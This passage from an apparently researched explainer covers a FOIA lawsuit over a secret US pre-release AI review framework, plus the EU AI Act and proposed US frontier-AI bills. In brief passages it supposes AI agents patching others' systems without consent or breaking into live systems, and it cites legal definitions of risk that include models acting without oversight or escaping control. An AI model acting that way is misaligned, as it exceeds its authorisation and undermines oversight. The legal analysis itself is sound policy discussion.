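It is also unclear whether the act covers false reports. If an AI agent reports a flaw that doesn't exist, Alder would have to argue that the act protects an honest mistake. This may matter less than it used to, because experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive say companies have become better at separating real flaws from nonsense.

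The act fits poorly when an agent does more than report. Under the U.S. Code, a company may apply a fix to its own systems but needs written consent to apply one to somebody else's. An agent that repaired every vulnerable water pump it could reach without that consent would be outside the act, however good its fixes were.

Likewise, if an agent finds flaws by breaking into live systems without permission, the statute might protect Alder's report to the government, but not the break-in. Since 2022, Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. K&L Gates points out that this policy doesn't stop civil lawsuits or state prosecutions, and that any administration can change it.

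## The lawsuit over the framework's records

The government hasn't published the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE or the text of the pre-release review framework. In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works to stop American government from becoming more authoritarian, asked for both under FOIA, and then sued. Officials eventually identified 30 records covered by the request and withheld every page.

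### How a FOIA request works

A requester doesn't have to give a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide. FOIA has nine exemptions, and the government is relying on four of them:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute tells agencies to withhold.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential business information that the government got from somebody else.
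- Exemption 5 covers internal documents that an agency could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit, such as legal advice.

Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from releasing the record, unless the law prohibits release. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest. The usual exception, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado described it, is for parts "inextricably intertwined" with exempt material.

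A requester who is refused can sue, and the agency must then justify the refusal. It usually submits sworn statements and a Vaughn index (named after a 1973 case), which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The judge can read the records in private and order the agency to release them.

FOIA applies to agencies but not to the President's closest staff. ONCD, the White House cyber office, accepts that it is an agency and proposed its first FOIA regulations in March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*. But it doesn't process requests for the separate White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. If a memo about the framework exists only in the White House Office, this lawsuit probably can't force its release.

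### From the requests to the refusal

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the export-control bureau, BIS. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asked for the framework's text and GOLD EAGLE's terms. For each programme, it also asked which companies were taking part, invited or under consideration, and what legal authority the government relied on.

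Protect Democracy wanted the agencies to expedite its requests. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026). That claim has some support, since ONCD (2026) reported a backlog of 144 requests for the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, though it had received only 13 new ones. Still, the main document was seven pages long, and officials had finished it a week before the request.

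The group sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. In a motion filed the same day, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over all non-exempt records by 30 September. It acknowledged that judges rarely issue such orders in FOIA cases, but pointed out that they have done so when records would otherwise arrive too late to be useful. In 2006, for example, a judge in the same court ordered faster processing of records on the legal justification for President Bush's warrantless wiretapping while Congress was holding hearings on it.

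Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argued that the case was urgent because Congress was about to decide whether to renew the 2015 information-sharing act, which GOLD EAGLE depends on, and because developers were releasing new models every few weeks or months under rules that outsiders could not examine. It also contrasted the government's secrecy with OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI published a 37-page report about six weeks after the incident, and independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day.

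The Office of Science and Technology Policy produced 132 pages within two weeks. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), who received a copy from Protect Democracy, reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything. The pages still showed that Michael Kratsios, the office's director, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

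Protect Democracy narrowed its request in a joint report that the two sides filed with the court on 15 September. It still wanted the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, the documents identifying trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. It no longer asked for a list of the companies in GOLD EAGLE or of the developers taking part in the framework.

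ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October, refusing everything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement reached in September. That doesn't necessarily mean the government broke the agreement, because a promise to search and respond usually leaves an agency free to claim exemptions. Protect Democracy posted the letter and its index online, and Bot Mutiny described the contents:

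| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The last row is useful even without the text of the messages, which are all emails except for one Commerce Department letter. They identify partners "cleared" for access to a covered model before its release. If the word "cleared" is the government's, it is further evidence that officials could veto partners. The earliest message was sent the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, five weeks before the framework was finished. The Commerce letter may be the one of 26 June that let about 100 organisations use Mythos.

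The index has no record of GOLD EAGLE's terms. Companies may have joined without receiving any written terms, or the terms may be at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department. Protect Democracy hadn't sent that department a request.

### Whether the framework is classified

On 3 August, before anyone had requested the framework, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the administration wouldn't publish it, saying that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". This suggests the framework was unclassified. Yet ONCD now claims Exemption 1 for it, writing that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

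The remark has limited legal force. The federal appeals court in Washington holds that an earlier disclosure defeats Exemption 1 only if it was official and documented and contained the specific information requested. An anonymous comment about whether a document is classified does not disclose its contents. Officials could also have classified the framework later.

If officials classified the records after receiving the request, they had to follow a stricter procedure. The classification order that President Obama signed in 2009 required them to consider each document individually, with the agency's head, deputy head or senior classification official personally involved or directing the work. The order also has three levels of secrecy, for information whose release could cause "damage", "serious damage" or "exceptionally grave damage". ONCD's phrase, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, matches none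 of these. That may be careless drafting, but the government will need to be more precise in its sworn statements.

Officials' handling of the documents is better evidence for Protect Democracy than the remark. Seeing classified information requires a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a reason to know it. Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August. Some employees of AI companies have clearances, but people briefed on the text soon described it to reporters, which would have been reckless if it were classified. Officials also can't lawfully send classified information to a company by ordinary email, which raises the question of whether the messages on trusted partners were classified.

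The government's best argument is that the framework and the classified benchmark are hard to separate. The framework might reveal what the classified tests look for or how capable a model can be before it counts as covered. The Next Web observed that an adversary could use this information to learn what the government doesn't check. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, the White House has similarly argued that some aspects of the evaluation need to stay secret.

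The names of trusted partners could be sensitive too. Knowing which 30 organisations already had an unreleased model would greatly help a foreign intelligence service that wanted it, especially if one was a small water company with poor security. The classification order lets officials classify a compilation even when each item in it is harmless.

Judges tend to accept the executive's predictions of harm to national security if the predictions are logical and reasonably detailed, but they still ask what a particular disclosure would reveal. In a 2025 case in the same court, summarised by the Department of Justice (2025), an agency had withheld parts of a letter written by two senators after the CIA had released a redacted version. The main question was whether release would improperly expose intelligence activities, sources or methods.

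Protect Democracy says it wants only the unclassified rules and terms, not classified information, so it would have little to dispute if officials had blacked out only a threshold or a description of a test. It objects to the claim that not one sentence in seven pages can be released. Some of the framework may well be properly classified, but there is little reason to classify the reported statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

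### Whether a list of partners is cyber-threat data

The government relies on the 2015 information-sharing act for Exemption 3. If a company shares a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with the government under the act, agencies must withhold it "without discretion". The act clearly qualifies as the kind of statute Exemption 3 requires. The parties dispute whether these records contain either kind of information.

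The definition of a threat indicator covers information needed to describe or identify things like a security flaw, a method of exploiting one, or the harm an attack caused. The name of a bank with early access to a model isn't any of these. If an email mentioned a flaw the bank had found, the government could properly remove that sentence.

"Defensive measure" is the more promising label. Congress defined it as an action, procedure, technique or other measure that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat or flaw. The government could argue that giving a dangerous model to defenders first is a procedure for mitigating threats, and that the list of defenders is part of that procedure. But the act requires the measure to be "applied to an information system" or to the information on one. Choosing which hospital gets a model probably doesn't meet that requirement, though installing a fix on the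 hospital's servers does.

Another problem is that the act protects what companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework and then showed it to companies. The messages about partners likewise went from officials to developers, though the government's partial answer is that it derived the names from customer lists that companies had submitted.

This looks like the weakest of the government's four grounds, at least for withholding whole documents. If it succeeded, agencies could use a law about sharing threat data to hide almost any arrangement with a cybersecurity purpose, including the arrangement's own rules. The act's possible expiry on 11 December wouldn't help Protect Democracy much, since the act would still cover information shared before then.

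### Customer lists as commercial secrets

Exemption 4 fits the partner messages much better. The leading case is *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, which began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department for the food stamp revenue of every shop in the country. Lower courts had long required the government to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected that test and held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

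Customer lists are a typical example of confidential business information. Developers have good reason to hide theirs from competitors, and ONCD describes the lists it received as confidential. If officials promised to protect them, the government's case under *Argus Leader* is strong.

Protect Democracy could respond that some of the names are no longer private. Reporters already knew that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, and a partner may have announced its access. The government can't claim confidentiality for a name that the developer has published.

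It is harder to say whether the government "obtained" the information from anybody. Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, sends ONCD the names of 40 customers it wants to give early access to its model, and ONCD replies that it has cleared 31. Alder supplied the 40 names, but the government decided to accept 31 and reject nine.

A federal appeals court in New York drew a similar distinction in 2010, in a case where Bloomberg had asked the Federal Reserve which banks had taken emergency loans during the financial crisis. The court held that the Fed hadn't obtained the details of the loans from the banks, because those details didn't exist until the Fed decided to lend. By the same reasoning, nobody was a cleared partner until officials cleared them. But the judge in Washington doesn't have to follow that decision.

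The government would reply that it can't reveal the 31 approvals without revealing 31 of Alder's customers. That is a good reason to withhold the customers' names, but a much weaker one to withhold the rest of the messages, which presumably include dates, senders, the name of the model and possibly the conditions of access. A version with only the customers blacked out would still show how officials treated the companies' proposals. It would also show which developers received the messages, which would partly answer a question that Protect Democracy dropped in September.

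### Whether the framework is internal advice

The government also claims Exemption 5 for the framework. It cites three privileges across the framework and the draft order, covering discussion before a decision, communications with a lawyer, and communications with the President or close advisers.

The privilege for discussion before a decision lets officials debate options candidly, but it doesn't normally cover the decision itself. In 1975, the Supreme Court considered a request by the retailer Sears for memos in which the labour board's top lawyer decided whether to bring cases. The Court let the board withhold memos that sent a case forward, because the process was continuing, but required it to release memos that closed a case, because they were final and set out the reasons the agency had acted on. Lawyers call such documents "working law", and courts apply the rule to stop agencies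 from developing secret law.

The framework is finished, and at least one developer has since gone through a review, so it looks like a working document rather than a proposal. The appeals court in Washington has applied the working-law rule to tax advice that didn't formally bind the officials who received it. That ruling would weaken a government argument that the framework isn't "law" because no company has to follow it. The framework presumably sets out how officials should handle models and choose partners, which is enough to make it a policy in use even if developers can decline to take part.

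Officials might also argue that the framework is still changing. That would justify withholding notes about a possible second version, but most government policies change eventually, and an agency can't keep its current rules secret on that basis.

The White House has said it discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *View*. The companies' involvement creates a further problem because Exemption 5 applies only to communications within or between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to letters between the Interior Department and Indian tribes about water rights, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests. AI developers also have their own interests in how the government reviews their products.

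The government can point out that it closely controlled access at the August briefing, and that telling a few companies isn't the same as telling the public. That distinction could matter for Exemption 1. It helps less with Exemption 5, which protects private discussion inside the government, because a document that officials present for outsiders to follow isn't internal advice.

The presidential privilege is probably the government's best chance of withholding the framework. It can cover final documents as well as drafts, so the working-law rule doesn't automatically defeat it. If the President or a close adviser received the framework as part of making a decision, the government could argue that releasing it would reveal how that decision was made.

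Protect Democracy might answer with a 2013 decision by another judge in the same court. In that case, the State Department had cited this privilege in refusing to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign development aid. The judge ordered its release, partly because the government had distributed the directive well beyond the President's advisers for agencies to carry out. Officials have shared the framework even more widely, by showing it to private companies. It also seems to be agencies' work rather than a message to or from the President, although the sworn statements may show otherwise.

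### The draft order of 24 May

Protect Democracy asked for records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The government offered one record, a draft executive order dated nine days before President Trump signed the final one. The draft reportedly includes a discussion of authorities by ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law.

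This is the record the government is most likely to withhold, because a draft predates the decision, lawyers' comments on it are legal advice, and the final version was for the President to sign. Protect Democracy could still ask for any purely factual passages, or argue that the agencies later adopted the advice as their own position, though adoption is hard to prove. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington let the government withhold an opinion from the same legal office about the FBI's access to telephone records, because the FBI hadn't adopted the opinion as its policy.

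A similar request failed in November 2026, when a lawsuit over it was dismissed. Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026) describes the four-year effort to obtain a Justice Department analysis of whether the government would need new legislation to issue a digital dollar. The department withheld the analysis as legal advice and internal deliberation, even though the President who had asked for it was out of office and his successor opposed a digital dollar.

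The index doesn't show that the framework lacks a legal basis. FOIA gives access to existing records and doesn't require officials to write down their reasoning. An agency that relies on its ordinary powers to give advice and run tests may never have produced a separate memo. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also routinely reviews proposed executive orders, so it could have a formal opinion in its files, but Protect Democracy didn't send the department a request.

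The claim of privilege also does not suggest that the lawyers were worried, because the privilege covers advice that something is clearly lawful as well as advice that it is not.

The discussion took place before officials launched GOLD EAGLE and 68 days before the date on the framework, so it can't have analysed the framework's final text. If the searches were thorough, the four agencies seem to have had no later document explaining the legal authority for either programme as it now operates. The framework itself probably doesn't explain it either, because if it did, the government would have had reason to list it as a record on legal authority.

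Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these issues. FOIA provides a limited version of that right. The public can obtain an interpretation that an agency has adopted and acts on, but generally not the advice that officials received before adopting it.

### What the court could order

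Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. Normally, the government would next file sworn statements defending each exemption, and both sides would ask the judge to decide without a trial, because disputes over government documents rarely need witnesses.

Withholding every page of the framework is risky, though the government has taken the same approach elsewhere. *Govt. Motion for Summary Judgment Memo. of Law* (2026), a U.S. government brief from May in another case, defends withholding an entire legal memorandum under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5, the same exemptions the government claims for the framework. But withholding a legal memorandum is easier to defend than withholding a set of rules for companies, and the judge could read all seven pages of the framework in a few minutes.

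If the case gets that far, a partial release of the framework seems the most likely result. Even some supporters of publication would accept one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right backed the letter, according to Semafor. Protect Democracy has a weaker case for obtaining the partners' names, and its case for obtaining the draft order is weaker still.

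Even a favourable ruling could come too late for many people who wanted the records. The agencies could appeal, and judges often let an agency keep a disputed document secret during an appeal because disclosure cannot be undone. The 30 September deadline that Protect Democracy asked for has passed, and developers have since released several new models.

The administration could end much of the dispute by publishing the framework voluntarily, since it can declassify information and waive its own privileges. The National Cyber Director would presumably have to recommend this. Sean Cairncross, who carried out the June order in that role, is leaving, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, will succeed him, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Davies would have less freedom over anything that qualifies as threat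 data under the 2015 act, because Congress requires agencies to withhold it.

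## Laws and bills that replace consent with a duty

A court can order the government to release its review framework, but only a law can require developers to follow it. The European Union already has a law that binds developers of the most capable models, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. In 2023, President Biden tried to impose a duty on developers under the Defense Production Act of 1950, but it lasted less than fifteen months.

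### Biden's reporting rule

Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) opened by citing the Constitution and the laws in general terms, as the June 2026 order does. But section 4.2 also relied on a specific statute, the Cold War-era Defense Production Act.

Section 4.2 of Biden's AI executive order gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models", according to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. Until Commerce wrote its own technical definition, the main threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than any public model was then known to have used.

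Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) explained that the order required companies to tell the government about their training activities, their cybersecurity protections and the results of their safety tests. They didn't have to pass a test, hand over the model or wait for an answer before release. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* quotes a press report in which a White House spokesperson said the mandate would be enforceable. Under the Defense Production Act, wilfully refusing to supply information can bring a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company that can afford to train such a model, and up to a year in prison, which is a better deterrent.

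Commerce relied on section 705 of the Act, which lets the government collect information it needs to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce sent its first demands to developers in early 2024, and that September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports.

Critics argued that an industry study eventually ends, whereas Biden's demand for continuing reports on the safety of a commercial product looked more like regulation. The government answered that the military would come to depend on these models, so it needed to know whether they were reliable and whether a foreign spy could steal them. Both arguments have merit. Section 705 supports a demand for information much more clearly than it would support a power to delay a release, which Biden didn't claim. No court ever decided whether Section 705 authorised the reporting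 requirement.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished its rule. The Congressional Research Service identifies the revoking document as Executive Order 14148. Congress had no part in creating or ending the duty.

### What the EU can enforce

Under the EU's AI Act, developers must test their own models, and the European Commission can check that they do. The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, then reduce the risks it finds. It must also secure the model and report serious incidents.

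These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's new powers, including the power to demand information, access models, require corrective measures and impose fines.

Enforcement would normally begin with a letter from the Commission. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents the Act requires a developer to keep, along with any other information it needs to judge compliance. The letter must state the request's legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. A company can be fined for refusing even if its model is safe, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

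Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* describes two purposes for this. To check compliance, the Office must first have found the information it gathered under Article 91 insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk, it can go straight to an evaluation, especially after a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, and the testers' access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

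If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

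The Act's duties are broad, and a voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Lawfare lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. They promise, for example, to give the AI Office a report on a new model's risks by about the time they launch it. A developer may refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but it must then show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. The American framework is not backed by a legal duty, so a developer that stays out is not officially required to show anything instead.

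The Act's powers over general-purpose models started on time, but other parts have been delayed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. General-purpose models on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but today's frontier models are all newer.

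The Act still leaves gaps that matter for safety testing. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, and Article 92 doesn't guarantee access to the model before its public release. The Act also applies only to models that a developer supplies in the EU. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, the Commission probably had no more right to see it than the British institute did.

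### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It places more duties on a company as the company grows:

- **Every frontier developer** must publish a report on a new model no later than the day it releases the model, including the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
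- **A large developer** must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does. It can't develop or run a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. "Large" means at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years.
- **A very large developer**, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also hire an "independent verification organization" that holds a government licence.

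The licensed organisation judges whether the company's plan is good enough, while the yearly auditor checks that the company follows it. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The organisation must report at least every six months and send its report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before Commerce sees it. Breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million a day.

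The government therefore wouldn't have to test any models itself. CAISI, which had a central role in the June draft, has no named role in the July bill. Under the draft, CAISI's director would have licensed the outside organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* shows $100 million a year for the work. The July bill gives the licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints.

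Under the bill's strongest power, the Secretary personally could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon, a model acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control. The power would cover models that the developer uses only internally, which export controls mostly don't cover.

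Suppose the bill is law and the Secretary serves a provisional order on Alder, the fictional developer, on 1 March 2027.

1. The order takes effect at once. Alder normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger is too close.
2. Alder has until 11 March to ask for a hearing inside the department. The Secretary must show Alder the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it.
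3. If Alder asks on the last day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. Without a final order, the provisional one lapses on 15 April at the latest.
4. If the Secretary issues a final order on 10 April, Alder can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court can set the order aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.
5. The final order lapses on 9 July unless the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

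Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who does it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

In June 2026 Anthropic got a letter with no technical details, and OpenAI got no document. The bill would require written reasons, a deadline and conditions for lifting the order. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order, including provisional ones, to Congress within three days.

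The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule might not have stopped the June letter, since Commerce could say that its reason was foreign military intelligence. It could be more useful against informal pressure, because it covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of restricting a model on this ground and lets the developer sue. A request like the one OpenAI received might qualify, but the company would have to be willing to go to court.

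### A statute for CAISI, and Anthropic's draft

The US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the House Science Committee advanced in June, would establish CAISI in law without requiring anyone to use it. As introduced, the bill would direct CAISI to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and give it no power to regulate. It would authorise $20 million a year, and Roll Call reported that the committee's Republican chairman wanted more. That whole section of the bill would expire after five years.

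For developers, the best part of the bill is confidentiality. Information they give to CAISI would be exempt from FOIA, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the activity it concerns. NIST's current AI statute has no such protection. The public would get much less from the bill, since CAISI could publish its evaluations but wouldn't have to.

The committee vote was 29 to 0, according to the Office of Congresswoman Foushee (2026), a co-sponsor. Members had first replaced the original text and added amendments, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, so some of these details may have changed. A bill to set up an AI centre and voluntary standards is also before the US Senate (2026), with two sponsors from each party.

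A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go much further. Developers that use more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release or face daily fines (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). This bill is the closest of these to a compulsory version of the current framework. But it sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperates could still release a model that did badly in testing.

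Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. It uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people and $1 billion, but a judge would make the final decision. Private evaluators would register with Commerce, assess developers periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finding it. Commerce could then ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

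Anthropic has an interest in this design because the department that would have to persuade a judge took the company's models offline for 19 days. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Security and Innovation Act | Anthropic's draft |
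|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Developers and licensed private organisations | CAISI | Developers and registered private evaluators |
| Does the duty bind? | Yes, and more heavily for larger developers | No | Yes |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary, with later court review | Nobody | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| Standard for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | None | Foreseeable, imminent risk of similar harm from a shorter list of causes |
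| What must be published | Risk plans, model reports, redacted audits and assessments, final orders | CAISI's standards and guidelines; evaluations are optional | Reports on new models |
| Does CAISI gain a statute? | No | Yes | No sign of one in press reports |

Both House bills appear in the table as introduced.

### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce a lapsed bill, but it has to go through committee again.

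*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The original bill would override most state laws on the same subjects, but the new version would override only weaker ones and add audits of companies that use AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

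Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push his AI Kill Switch Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, and let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after a system has caused certain catastrophic incidents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new safety agency exists.

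Even with a large majority, Democrats would need Republican votes to pass any of these measures. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans there. If President Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) noted that Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". Unless another serious incident changes his mind, a modest law on CAISI seems considerably more likely in 2027 than a power to stop releases.

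### Clear delegation

If Congress did pass a law, its survival in court would depend heavily on its wording. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it claims a power of great economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" didn't let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's power plants away from coal. By the same reasoning, NIST's power to develop test methods couldn't support a national licensing system for AI. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, agree in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the executive branch would need new legislation for this.

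The FRONTIER Act should pass that test easily. It specifies the official, the kind of order and the finding the official must make, so nobody would need to find the power in an old statute.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishers objected to paying for the observers that the government put on their boats, because the statute didn't clearly make them pay. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still delegate a decision to an agency, but it has to do so in the statute's text.

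The FRONTIER Act tells the Under Secretary to write criteria for when a change to a model is "substantial", and a judge would mostly respect those criteria. The bill is weaker on its most important term. It defines an "imminent" risk as one that is "present or impending", but "impending" is also vague. If Alder argued that a danger six months away isn't impending, the judge would decide what the word means without deferring to the Secretary, but would give much more weight to the Secretary's technical judgement about what the model can do.

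### Prior restraint

Courts apply the First Amendment most strictly to prior restraints, which are rules that stop speech before anyone hears it. They have not settled whether it protects frontier models at all. Mark and Scher think it probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people use the model to write, but not the weights.

The argument that code is protected speech relies partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and needed an export licence to share it. A federal district court held that his code was speech. An appeals panel agreed about source code, but the full court withdrew that opinion and the government then relaxed its rules, so the case is not binding precedent. A 2001 ruling against a website that posted a program for unlocking DVDs points the other way. The appeals court in New York accepted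 that code can be speech, but upheld the ban because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

An order against a model that can break into hospital networks looks more like the DVD case. The government would find it harder to defend an order that blocked a model because of the opinions in its answers.

If a court did treat a release as speech, the procedure for restricting it would be crucial. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to ban a film must go to court and justify the ban, that the censor may hold the film back only briefly before doing so, and that the court must decide promptly. Mark and Scher expect a licensing system for models to survive if it has similar safeguards. They think a law classifying AI research as secret would be much harder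 to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

The FRONTIER Act fits *Freedman* poorly. Alder might wait 40 days before a judge could consider whether the order was justified, and would have to bring the case itself. It could go to court earlier only to argue that the law itself is unconstitutional. Anthropic's draft fits well because the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop a model's use. However, a dangerous model would stay in use while the judge reads the evidence, though courts can act within hours in an emergency.

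A duty to publish test results compels speech, though it isn't a prior restraint. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, as on a food label. A developer could object that its estimate of catastrophic risk is an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on a similar reason to block the part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle content such as hate speech.

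### Statute or consent

Biden's reporting duty best shows why supporters want a statute, since a single presidential signature ended it. A statute is harder to end, but it can still expire. The CAISI bill would expire after five years, and the 2015 information-sharing act has already lapsed twice.

A statute would also treat companies more equally. A developer could work out its duties from the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, without being invited to a White House briefing. The law would bind even a reckless developer with no interest in pleasing the government, although a Chinese lab that only posts its weights online would still be very difficult to fine.

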